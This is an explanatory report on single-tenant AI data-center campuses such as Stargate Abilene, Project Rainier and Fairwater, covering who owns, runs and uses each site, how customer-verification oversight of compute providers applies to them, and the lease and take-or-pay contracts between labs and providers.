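# Single-tenant AI campuses: whether they count as rented or owned computing, and what their operators control and see

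## What an AI campus consists of, and why oversight asks who the customer is

A single-tenant AI campus is a data-center site that supplies computing power to one customer, usually a lab, meaning a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most capable AI models. The lab seldom owns much of the site. Other companies buy the land, put up the buildings, pay for the chips and often run them, while the lab commits to using the capacity. Stargate at Abilene in Texas, Amazon's Project Rainier and Microsoft's Fairwater are among the largest sites of roughly this kind. These campuses are hard to fit into government oversight of AI because several proposals rely on cloud companies to check who their customers are. That approach assumes that a company renting computing power can be told apart from a company using its own.

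Labs use this computing power mainly for training and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) as it processes data. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. Sites use different makes of chip, so analysts state their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a public dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to how chips compare on real work, so the unit suits only rough comparisons.

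Epoch AI puts the Abilene site at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million, within a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, for all the capacity that OpenAI, the site's customer, had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. Using the median, this one campus now has roughly 60% as much capacity as OpenAI had in total at that time.

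### The layers of a campus

An AI campus is built in layers, starting with land and electricity. A substation connects the site to the grid, diesel generators supply power during outages, and some sites also have a gas-fired power plant. The next layer is the buildings and their cooling equipment. A developer puts up the buildings and often stays on as landlord. The facility operator, which may be the developer, the tenant or a contractor, runs the power, cooling and physical security.

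The buildings contain servers, which are computers that combine general-purpose processors with AI chips and storage. The cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center records allows $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion is for servers and network gear and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. Real prices vary from site to site, but with a split of about two to one, whoever pays for the chips usually has more at stake than whoever owns the land and buildings.

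Training a large model spreads one computation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the network connecting them, within and between servers, must be very fast. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave this as one reason so much AI work had moved into very large facilities that labs use remotely.

The cloud software, the layer above the network, assigns machines to users, monitors the machines' temperature and power draw, and keeps the provider's billing records. The company that runs this software and the machines under it is the cluster operator. On an ordinary cloud, the cluster operator also splits each physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, so that different customers can share the hardware without reaching one another's data. A customer that takes whole servers can do without virtual machines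 and rent "bare metal". It then manages all the software on the machines itself, although the provider still controls the network, as Heim and colleagues point out.

The top layer of the stack is the lab's own software, which consists of the training code, the data, the weights, and the programs that deliver the finished model to users.

Each of these layers can belong to a different company. Epoch AI's data-center records have separate columns for the chip owner, user, investors, construction companies and energy companies, and Epoch AI warns that the chip owner may neither own nor operate the facility. At Abilene, it lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. A single layer can also have several owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes data centers that a technology company owns jointly with a developer or outside investors, often through a special-purpose vehicle,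 a company that exists to hold one project's assets and debts. In other cases, a technology company owns the whole site but has pledged it as security for a loan.

Sources also differ on what counts as one site. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* defines an AI data center as a group of nearby buildings, as a rule of thumb less than 10 kilometres apart, that share either a hardware owner or a facility operator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data-center operators to report energy and water use. It treats a campus as a facility that houses more than one data center, and each data center's operator must report on it separately. Two neighbouring halls holding the same lab's chips could therefore count as one data center under Epoch AI's definition and two under the regulation.

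### Three simple arrangements, and why the campus fits none of them

The European regulation also names the three arrangements people usually mean by owning or renting computing power. In an enterprise data center, one company runs the whole facility for its own needs. In a colocation data center, the operator sells space, power, cooling and security, and the tenants bring their own machines. In a co-hosting data center, the operator also supplies the machines, and customers run their programs on them. The public cloud is a co-hosting arrangement with many customers. When a customer rents processing, storage and networks this way and installs its own software, the service is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and the company that supplies the capacity is a compute provider.

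| Who runs each layer | Own machines, own building | Own machines, someone else's building | Shared cloud | Single-tenant campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, building, cooling | The user | The landlord | The compute provider or its landlord | Developer, compute provider or contractor |
| Chips, servers, network | The user | The tenant | The compute provider | Usually the compute provider |
| Cloud software | The user, if it wants any | The tenant, if it wants any | The compute provider | Compute provider, lab, or some of each |
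| The user's own programs | The user | The tenant | Each customer | The lab |
| Others using the site | None | Often, with machines of their own | Many, often on the same machines | None, or hardly any |

Like an enterprise data center, the campus exists to serve one company. But that company does not own the machines, and someone else may be able to switch them off. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the only large independent lab that owned most of the chips it used, and that was before SpaceX bought it.

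For the developer, the campus is colocation. The developer leases out a building with power and cooling, and the tenant installs the hardware. But the tenant is often a cloud company, and in that case the lab that uses the hardware is not named in the lease.

For the lab, the arrangement looks most like cloud computing, since it pays to use machines that belong to someone else. The European definition of co-hosting would allow for a single customer, because its wording is "one or more". But under that definition one operator provides both the machines and the building's supporting equipment as a service, and at a campus these may come from different companies under different contracts. A cloud company in a leased building is both a colocation customer of the developer and a co-hosting provider to the lab.

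A shared cloud provider with thousands of customers can give one customer's idle machines to another, and it loses little revenue when a small customer leaves. The operator of a single-tenant campus has no other customer on site, so it can't quickly reassign machines that its tenant stops using.

These categories can also change while the buildings stay the same. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that SpaceX had scaled up its data centers rapidly and then begun renting some of the capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. Chips that served their owner's lab one month could serve a competitor the next. Satellite photographs would not reveal the change, because they can show cooling units, generators and substations but not who owns the chips or which lab uses them.

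### The idea behind customer verification

Customer verification, or "know your customer", is a provider's duty to establish who its customers are. The case for applying it to computing begins with the fact that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips or more, which few companies can offer. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of what they used. A government that wants to know who is training powerful models could therefore ask a handful of suppliers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed the method from banking, where American law requires banks to identify their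 customers and the people behind them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. Under their proposal, a compute provider would do much the same for any customer whose use came near a set quantity of computation. It would record the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners (people who control the company or hold at least a quarter of it), ask what the computing was for, check the names against sanctions and export-control lists, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile.

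The supplier may also know things that a government does not. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can work out roughly how much computation a customer has bought. They also know how many chips the customer ordered and how these are connected, which gives a fair indication of whether the customer is training a model or running one, all without reading any code or data. They can also cut a customer off, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. This came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents. In January 2024 the US government proposed new duties for cloud infrastructure providers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's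 *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) presented as a way to detect malicious foreign activity.

Most of the difficulties that the proponents foresaw concern customers who hide. Egan and Heim discuss shell companies and "structuring", in which a customer breaks a large job into pieces that each stay under the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)

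 adds a simpler dodge: a customer whom one provider turns away can spread its work over several providers or countries.

The customer of a single-tenant campus is named in the press release, and often in the name of the project. This weakens part of the case Heim and colleagues made for enlisting compute providers. They argued partly that each provider typically serves several AI companies, so a regulator can reach many labs through one firm, and partly that a provider can pick out the few very large users from many small ones. Both points still apply to Amazon or Oracle as a whole, but not to a campus with only one customer.

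The provider may also not be independent of the lab. Heim and colleagues warn that when a lab owns its data centers, lab and provider are in effect the same body and have reason to collude, so a regulator may need whistleblower schemes or its own inspections. The provider at a single-tenant campus is a separate company, which should help. But it may have invested billions of dollars in a site with one paying customer, so it may be slow to report that customer and even slower to disconnect it.

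Customer verification may tell a government little about a campus whose only customer is already known, but some of these customers may not be known. Epoch AI names a user for 71 of the 96 sites in its records, and its researchers say the arrangement at any given site is often secret. Some of the other 25 may be ordinary clouds with many customers, or sites where construction has barely begun. Others may be campuses whose one customer has never been made public. At those, checking the customer, or requiring the building itself to be declared, could tell a government something new.

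## Abilene, Project Rainier and Fairwater: who owns, runs and uses each site

Stargate, Project Rainier and Fairwater are different kinds of thing. Stargate is OpenAI's building programme, with sites in several states, and Abilene is its first. Project Rainier is a single, very large cluster that Amazon set up with Anthropic across several sites, of which New Carlisle, Indiana, is the best documented. Fairwater is a data-center design that Microsoft has so far put into operation in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and in Fayetteville, Georgia, outside Atlanta. A comparison of owners and users therefore has to cover four sites: Abilene, New Carlisle, Mount Pleasant and Fayetteville.

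The companies mostly disclose who is involved and when buildings open. With a few exceptions, the figures for power and computing capacity are Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the real value. The power figures below are for IT power, the peak power that servers and network equipment can draw. They exclude cooling and lighting, so a campus that its developer advertises as 1.2 gigawatts can appear in Epoch AI's records at 824 megawatts.

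### Abilene

Lancium, an energy company, owns the land at Abilene, secured the grid connection and manages the campus's power. Crusoe, which builds AI data centers and sells cloud computing, designed and built the data center and operates it. Crusoe (2026) described this division of labour in July 2026, when it announced that the two companies would repeat it at Childress, also in Texas. Crusoe's law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), negotiated a ground lease for the site, so whoever owns the buildings rents the land under them. Most of the electricity comes from the regional grid. The campus also has a gas-fired plant of about 350 megawatts, which Oracle has described as a backup. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the developers originally had cryptocurrency mining in mind and changed course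 after ChatGPT.

Crusoe (2024) announced the first two Abilene buildings in October 2024 as a build-to-suit project, meaning one constructed to a future tenant's specification. It financed them through a $3.4 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. In May 2025 the partners added six buildings and took the venture to $15 billion. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, reports that one "Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant" has a long-term lease on all eight buildings and their 32 data halls. (A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers on the largest scale.) The notice doesn't name the tenant, which is Oracle, on a 15-year lease. Crusoe's (2025) announcement of the same deal mentions neither Oracle nor OpenAI.

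Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and runs them as part of its cloud service, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) names both the service and the hardware, Nvidia's GB200 systems. Crusoe broke ground in June 2024, and Oracle began delivering racks a year later. Later dates come partly from the companies and partly from photographs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the first building in full operation around 26 September 2025, the second in late December, and the third and fourth in May 2026.

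In September 2026 Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that six of Abilene's eight buildings, which hold 618 megawatts (75 percent of the campus's capacity), had been handed over to the customer. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reproduces the remarks. Epoch AI takes them to mean that the chips are installed and ready to use, since Oracle supplies the chips and does not run the building.

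Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI counts them as running from about 1 November, a guess based on the pace of construction. In March 2026 the eighth building looked roughly as the third had in September 2025, so Epoch AI assumed it would take the same seven months to come into service. But elsewhere Epoch AI dates the third building's start to late May, eight months after the September photographs, which would put the opening of the last buildings in late November. Epoch AI now lists 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts for Abilene. About 764,000 H100-equivalents and 618 megawatts of that are based on Oracle's statement that the buildings are ready, and the remaining quarter is extrapolated.

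Crusoe said in 2025 that each building would hold up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s", a label that could mean a rack of 72 chips, a module of two, or a single chip. Epoch AI interprets it as 50,000 single chips, and Oracle's delivery figures support that reading. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Oracle had delivered 42 percent of the campus's capacity. By September the share was 75 percent, and Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered 131,000 chips there during the quarter. If those chips account for the added 33 percent of capacity, the whole campus would hold about 400,000, or about 50,000 in each of its eight buildings.

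OpenAI's use of the site is also unusually well documented, because both the lab and its compute provider have publicly named models trained there. OpenAI (2025) said in September 2025 that it had started early training and inference at the site. In April 2026 it said it had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, and Magouyrk said in September that GPT-6 Astra was trained there too.

### Microsoft's buildings next door

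In September 2025, OpenAI was still listing a possible 600-megawatt expansion near the Abilene campus. According to The Information, OpenAI later declined it, and Oracle planned to go ahead for a different AI customer before also dropping the idea. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said in March 2026 that the company had considered expanding there but chose to put the capacity in other locations. Press reports also linked Nvidia and Meta to the expansion site.

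Crusoe (2026) announced on 27 March 2026 that it would put up two buildings for Microsoft beside the existing eight at Abilene, with 336 megawatts of IT power in each and a 900-megawatt power plant on the site. Crusoe expects to connect the first new building to power in mid-2027. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the two buildings will have about 1.48 million H100-equivalents by late 2027, assuming Microsoft installs Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips. That would be nearly 50% more computing capacity than the eight older buildings, using less power. As of late 2026, the expansion is still under construction and has no computing capacity.

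How many tenants Abilene will then have depends on whether its two parts count as one site. Lancium owns the land under both, and Crusoe is the developer of both. Epoch AI lists them separately, with different chip owners, but under its own definition, neighbouring buildings are one data center if they share a facility operator. If Crusoe goes on to run Microsoft's buildings as it runs Oracle's, the two parts would count as one data center with two competing users. A government that recorded Abilene by landowner or developer would list the same company for both parts.

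The episode also shows how late the customer can change. The expansion was intended first for OpenAI, then for an unnamed customer of Oracle's, and then for Microsoft. Land clearing had begun in November 2025, before OpenAI's withdrawal became public. Crusoe's announcement for the one-gigawatt Childress campus describes the user only as "a leading hyperscale technology company", so it is also unclear who will use that site.

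### Project Rainier

Fewer companies are involved in Rainier. Amazon designs the Trainium2 chips, the servers, the network and the data centers, and its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs them. Amazon presents this as an advantage over most other cloud providers because it can control everything from a chip's components to the building's design. It describes the data centers as its own, and neither Amazon nor Epoch AI names a separate landlord or developer. It is therefore reasonable to infer that Amazon owns the land and buildings, though the evidence is weaker than for its ownership of the chips.

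Each server has sixteen Trainium2 chips, and four servers form what Amazon calls an UltraServer, in which the 64 chips exchange data over fast dedicated links. A second network connects the UltraServers within and between data centers. In late 2025, Amazon announced that the cluster was fully operational, with nearly half a million chips. In the same announcement, it described connecting tens of thousands of UltraServers, but half a million chips would fill fewer than 8,000, so company figures need as much caution as estimates from satellite images.

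Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists 18 working buildings, 1,037 megawatts and about 818,000 H100-equivalents at the Indiana site as of October 2026. It lists Amazon as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as the user. The site can draw about a quarter more power than Abilene but has about a fifth less computing capacity in H100-equivalents, because its Trainium2 chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newer chips. Seven buildings were running by June 2025, eleven by that December and sixteen by March 2026. Fourteen more should follow by early 2028. If Amazon fits them with its next chip, Trainium3, the site would reach about 1.75 million H100-equivalents and 1,925 megawatts.

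These dates are less certain than Abilene's. Amazon cools the buildings mostly with outside air, so they lack the rooftop or ground-level chillers from which Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power. For the most recent buildings, Epoch AI started from a rule of thumb that a building enters service five months after its roof is complete, then added four months because some equipment was unfinished. The one good check is a statement by the chief executive of AWS, who said in an October 2025 interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That fits Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the first seven buildings.

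That remark makes it harder to tell how many chips Rainier's other sites hold. Amazon says that the project spans multiple data centers in the United States and names St. Joseph County, Indiana, as one of its sites. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported, citing one unnamed person, that it stretches over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. If Indiana alone held about 500,000 chips in October 2025, then the "nearly half a million" in Amazon's announcement leaves almost none for the other two states. Perhaps those sites were not yet running, or perhaps Amazon counted them towards a larger number. Amazon says in one line of the announcement that Anthropic's model, Claude, runs on more than a million Trainium2 chips, and in another that it expects this by the end of the year. Albergotti attributed the whole million to Rainier. Nobody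 has published a count for Pennsylvania or Mississippi, so only the Indiana site can be compared with Abilene building by building.

Albergotti also reported that most of Rainier's chips were doing inference. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evenings and paused those runs during the day, when more people were using Claude. The report is more than a year old, and the balance may have shifted since. If it is right, Anthropic's use of the quieter hours for training is good evidence that it has the chips day and night, whether it needs them or not.

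Amazon never says that Anthropic is the only customer, but it names no other, and Epoch AI lists no other at New Carlisle. Amazon describes the cluster as part of Elastic Compute Cloud, the service it uses to rent computers to anyone, and writes of keeping the capacity available to "customers". This wording may just be the habit of a company that rents out computers, but it leaves open whether Anthropic has an exclusive right to the sites or has simply taken all the space in them.

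### Fairwater in Wisconsin and in Georgia

The two Fairwater sites share a design and a cluster operator, and differ in who owns the property.

Microsoft built the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for itself. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* described a 315-acre site with three buildings, where hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips would work as a single cluster. The plan has since grown to eleven buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists one as operating since 16 April 2026, a date that comes from Microsoft, and estimates its capacity at about 446,000 H100-equivalents and 369 megawatts. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported in June that about 550 people worked there full time.

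Epoch AI expects the second building in February 2027 and the other nine around May 2028. The site would then have 4.5 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Abilene's present total. This projection is less reliable than the figure for the building already running, because Microsoft paused the second phase of construction in January 2025 and the land for the nine buildings was still being graded in May 2026.

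The Georgia site belongs to QTS, a data-center company owned by the investment firm Blackstone. Nelson's *QTS Buys 615 Acres in Fayetteville, Georgia* put the price of the land at $153.8 million and, in its headline, called the project the world's largest "multi-tenant" data-center campus. In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft announced that it had opened a Fairwater data center near Atlanta and told reporters that it was in Fayetteville, but would not say where. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) concluded that it was at the QTS campus, after the newspaper requested the city's occupancy records and learned that no other suitable site in Fayetteville had a permit for a data center to open. QTS replied that it does not disclose customers, and the county's development authority, which had helped bring QTS to the area,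 declined to comment.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now lists QTS as the builder and Microsoft as the tenant. Epoch AI estimates that two buildings began operating in October 2025 and two more in June 2026, with a total of about 769,000 H100-equivalents and 636 megawatts. In May it noted that two more shells were under construction on the campus and that it did not know whose they would be. QTS plans up to seven million square feet there, and the Microsoft facility that opened in 2025 covers a little over one million, so it is quite possible that Microsoft will share the campus with other tenants, as OpenAI will with Microsoft at Abilene.

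Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fibre network, and plans to add others. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the network lets one training job use chips in different states, because no single location has enough land and power. According to Epoch AI's July figures, the two sites together have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and a little over 1,000 megawatts, more than Abilene, although each alone is smaller. An outsider estimating how large a model Microsoft or a customer could train would have to consider the network as well as the buildings.

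Microsoft's list of whom that network supports is plain enough. It names OpenAI, its own AI Superintelligence Team, its Copilot assistant "and other leading AI workloads". Epoch AI marks both OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users of each site, and neither Microsoft nor Epoch AI gives their shares. (OpenAI has another project in Wisconsin, a Stargate site that Oracle is developing with Vantage Data Centers. It has nothing to do with Fairwater.)

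### Which of the sites serves one lab

The table compares the four sites. "Inferred" marks an entry that follows from the circumstances but none of the companies has stated outright. The power and capacity figures are Epoch AI's estimates of what is already running.

| | Abilene | New Carlisle (Rainier) | Mount Pleasant (Fairwater) | Fayetteville (Fairwater) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium | Amazon (inferred) | Microsoft (inferred) | QTS |
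| Buildings | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital | Amazon (inferred) | Microsoft | QTS |
| Chips | Oracle | Amazon | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Facility operator | Crusoe, with Lancium managing the power | Amazon | Microsoft (inferred) | QTS (inferred) |
| Cluster operator | Oracle | Amazon | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| User | OpenAI | Anthropic; no statement that it is the only one | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely), shares unknown | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely), shares unknown |
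| IT power | 824 MW, of which Oracle has confirmed 618 MW | 1,037 MW | 369 MW | 636 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 1.02 million | 818,000 | 446,000 | 769,000 |
| Date of the estimate | November 2026 | October 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Still to come | Two Microsoft buildings next door, 2027 | 14 buildings, early 2028 | 10 buildings, 2027 to 2028 | Two shells, tenant unknown |

Abilene fits the phrase "built for one lab" best. Oracle leases all eight buildings, Oracle and OpenAI both say publicly that OpenAI uses them, and no source mentions another user. But Crusoe and its investors built the campus for Oracle, and were already doing so in October 2024, three months before the announcement of Stargate. OpenAI's place there therefore depends on its contract with Oracle, not on the lease. Nothing in the machines ties them to OpenAI either. Oracle told investors in September that chips whose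 contracts had come up for renewal elsewhere in its cloud had been renewed or resold at a 20 percent premium, and it had been ready to give the Abilene expansion to someone else. If OpenAI gave up its capacity, Oracle could offer the site to a new customer with the buildings, chips and cloud software unchanged.

The evidence that New Carlisle has a single tenant is nearly as strong. Anthropic is the only known user, and it reportedly switches the machines between inference during the day and training in the evening, which suggests that it has use of them at all hours. However, neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said that no one else uses the site. The evidence is weaker for Rainier as a whole, because it isn't clear which buildings in Pennsylvania and Mississippi belong to the project or who else might be using them.

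Of the three sites, Fairwater fits the single-tenant description worst. Microsoft says it serves at least two organisations that train frontier models, one of which is Microsoft itself. At Mount Pleasant, that makes it something like an enterprise data center that also serves an important outside customer. At Fayetteville, Microsoft rents the buildings from QTS and divides the computing inside them between itself and its customers, so the buildings have one tenant but the cluster has two or more users.

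Microsoft's publicity makes it easy to miss that Fairwater is not a single-tenant site. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at the company, contrasted Fairwater with a traditional data center that runs millions of applications "for multiple customers", and said that a Fairwater site runs one complex job. He was describing the size of the job, and a cluster that gives all its chips to one training run at a time can still serve both OpenAI and Microsoft's own researchers. Microsoft may also have set aside whole buildings for OpenAI, which would make those buildings single-tenant, but it has published nothing that would settle this.

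The difference matters for any rule about checking customers. At Abilene, such a rule would cover all known use of the site, because all the chips in use there serve Oracle customers. At Fairwater, it would cover OpenAI's share but not Microsoft's, since a company is not its own customer, and only Microsoft would know how large its share is.

From 2027, it will also be unclear whose models run in part of Abilene. Crusoe describes the two new buildings as a dedicated campus for Microsoft's large-scale AI workloads, and Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the likely user of the chips that Microsoft will own there. But Microsoft also rents out computing, so the buildings may run its customers' models, its own or both.

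## The contracts that lie between renting and owning

An owner can use a property, keep others from using it, alter it, sell it, and keep whatever value remains at the end. The contracts behind a campus such as Abilene, where OpenAI buys computing from Oracle and Oracle leases from Crusoe's venture, divide these powers among the companies. A lab may hold one of these powers over a campus or nearly all, depending on its contracts.

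The contracts also split four risks. A site may open late or over budget (construction risk), stand idle (vacancy risk), or lose value sooner than planned because better chips come out (obsolescence risk). A company that owes money for it may be unable to pay (default risk). A lab can carry most of an owner's risks while holding few of an owner's powers.

### Renting a rival's cluster on 90 days' notice

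A cloud agreement that either side can end at short notice gives a lab the fewest rights. The lab may use the machines while the agreement lasts. The provider keeps all other rights and has to find another customer when the agreement ends.

Anthropic has an agreement of this kind for a cluster that xAI, a competing lab, built for its own model, Grok. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and in May it gave Anthropic use of all of Colossus 1, which *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) put at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI continued at a second site, Colossus 2, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said training had already moved there. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), however, cites a Bloomberg account that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

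The deal soon grew. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter, compares the terms that each company has filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In June Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 chips at both sites. By October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month from December, and up to $120.5 billion in total. Most of that total is not guaranteed, because either side can give 90 days' notice once two initial periods end, in January and March 2027. The earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May.

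Anthropic may well let its computing agreements with SpaceX end. *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (金融界, 2026), published by a Chinese finance site in November, carried a report from a meeting between Anthropic executives and stock analysts that the agreements would not run beyond the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take all the capacity back. SpaceX's lawyers had likewise told the regulator in June that, given the shortage, other customers would easily absorb the machines, or SpaceX could use them for its own models. SpaceX already has other customers, including Google, which pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). The start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026).

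Musk also said that SpaceX reserved the right to reclaim the computing if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Willison (2026) remarked in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. From 2027 SpaceX can give notice without a reason, so it won't need to show harm. A provider that can resell its machines within weeks would lose little revenue by disconnecting a lab.

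### Take-or-pay

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity over an agreed period, whether or not it uses that capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates from the company's amended share prospectus that Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion on these terms. The total includes $121.3 billion to Google, $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and $110.0 billion to Amazon, which runs Project Rainier.

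The lab owes the money only as the providers deliver the capacity, so the providers bear the construction risk and lose revenue if a building is late. After delivery, the lab takes on the vacancy risk and, for the length of the contract, much of the obsolescence risk, since it keeps paying the agreed price even if newer chips would do the same work for less. In return, the lab gets a firm claim on the machines, but it can't sell them, and the provider keeps them when the contract ends.

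A lab can still bear some construction risk, because the computing it contracted for may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that Anthropic had commitments of all kinds worth about $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was either open to termination or conditional on such things as a supplier obtaining finance, buildings or permits. Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda includes $34.9 billion that ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic would lose no money in that case, but it would lose capacity that it may have planned a model around.

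### Leasing the building, leasing the chips and hiring an operator

The tenant in a build-to-suit lease promises many years of rent, normally before the building exists, and the developer borrows against that promise to pay for construction. At Abilene, Oracle signed a 15-year lease, and JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion. While the work was under way, leaders of the developer, Crusoe, said they had never built anything close to this scale, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. The construction risk lay mainly with the developer, its investors and its lender. Once the halls are ready, Oracle owes the rent even if they stand empty. The landlord keeps whatever the buildings are worth after the lease ends.

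In colocation, the tenant brings its own machines, whether or not the building was designed for that tenant. Oracle's deal at Abilene is colocation in buildings designed for the tenant. Oracle holds all five powers over the chips there, but it can only use the buildings, keep others out, and make whatever alterations the lease allows. OpenAI, which signed neither the lease nor the chip orders, has only what Oracle sells it.

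Under a chip lease, the company that runs the machines does not own them. In the simplest version, investors set up a special-purpose vehicle that buys the chips with borrowed money and rents them to the lab. xAI did this in 2025. Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) described a vehicle that would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for Colossus 2, with Nvidia among the investors. The lease was to run for five years, and Verdict reported that the lenders' security would be the chips, not xAI's own assets.

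The fund behind it belongs to Valor Equity Partners, the firm of Musk's friend Antonio Gracias. tedmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* noted that one $5.4 billion part of the deal was a "triple net" lease, which means that the tenant pays for upkeep, insurance and taxes on top of the rent. Fortune (2026) reported that Valor's vehicles collected about $885 million in 2025 and another $857 million in January and February 2026. An xAI subsidiary had sold the chips to Valor before renting them back, and SpaceX's auditor concluded that the subsidiary had never really given up control of them and that Valor was in effect a lender. JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* reported that SpaceX has also guaranteed the rent. So investors who first relied on the resale value of used chips now have a claim on a much larger company.

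SpaceX signed a far bigger chip lease on 1 December 2026. Under the terms reported in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), a vehicle managed by the investment firm Apollo will buy the equipment in batches. SpaceX pays 15 percent of each batch's price before the purchase, then a nineteenth of the rest every quarter, with interest at about 8.28 percent. The vehicle therefore recovers the full price in nineteen quarters, less than five years, even if the chips are nearly worthless by then. SpaceX carries the obsolescence risk on machines that it doesn't formally own.

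Anthropic now combines all of these. Its prospectus describes a programme, Anthropic Direct, for setting up its own data centers. Anthropic leases the chips, other companies provide the buildings and power, and those companies or others run the site. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first of these facilities opened in 2026 and that the prospectus names Fluidstack, a cloud company, as a provider of "development and operations services". Sacra's *Fluidstack Anchors Anthropic Data Centers* places Fluidstack's building work for Anthropic in Texas and New York.

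Fluidstack works under an operator contract, in which a company runs a site for a fee on behalf of whoever holds the lease or the title. The operator has physical custody of the machines but none of an owner's powers over them. The leases still determine who bears the four risks, apart from whatever the operator owes for its own mistakes.

The chip leases under Anthropic Direct run for five years, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts their rent at $125.2 billion before interest. Some of the power and building contracts run for 20 years, with annual increases and no cap on the fuel costs that Anthropic must cover. Anthropic therefore has to use four generations of chips in these buildings or pay for buildings it can't fill.

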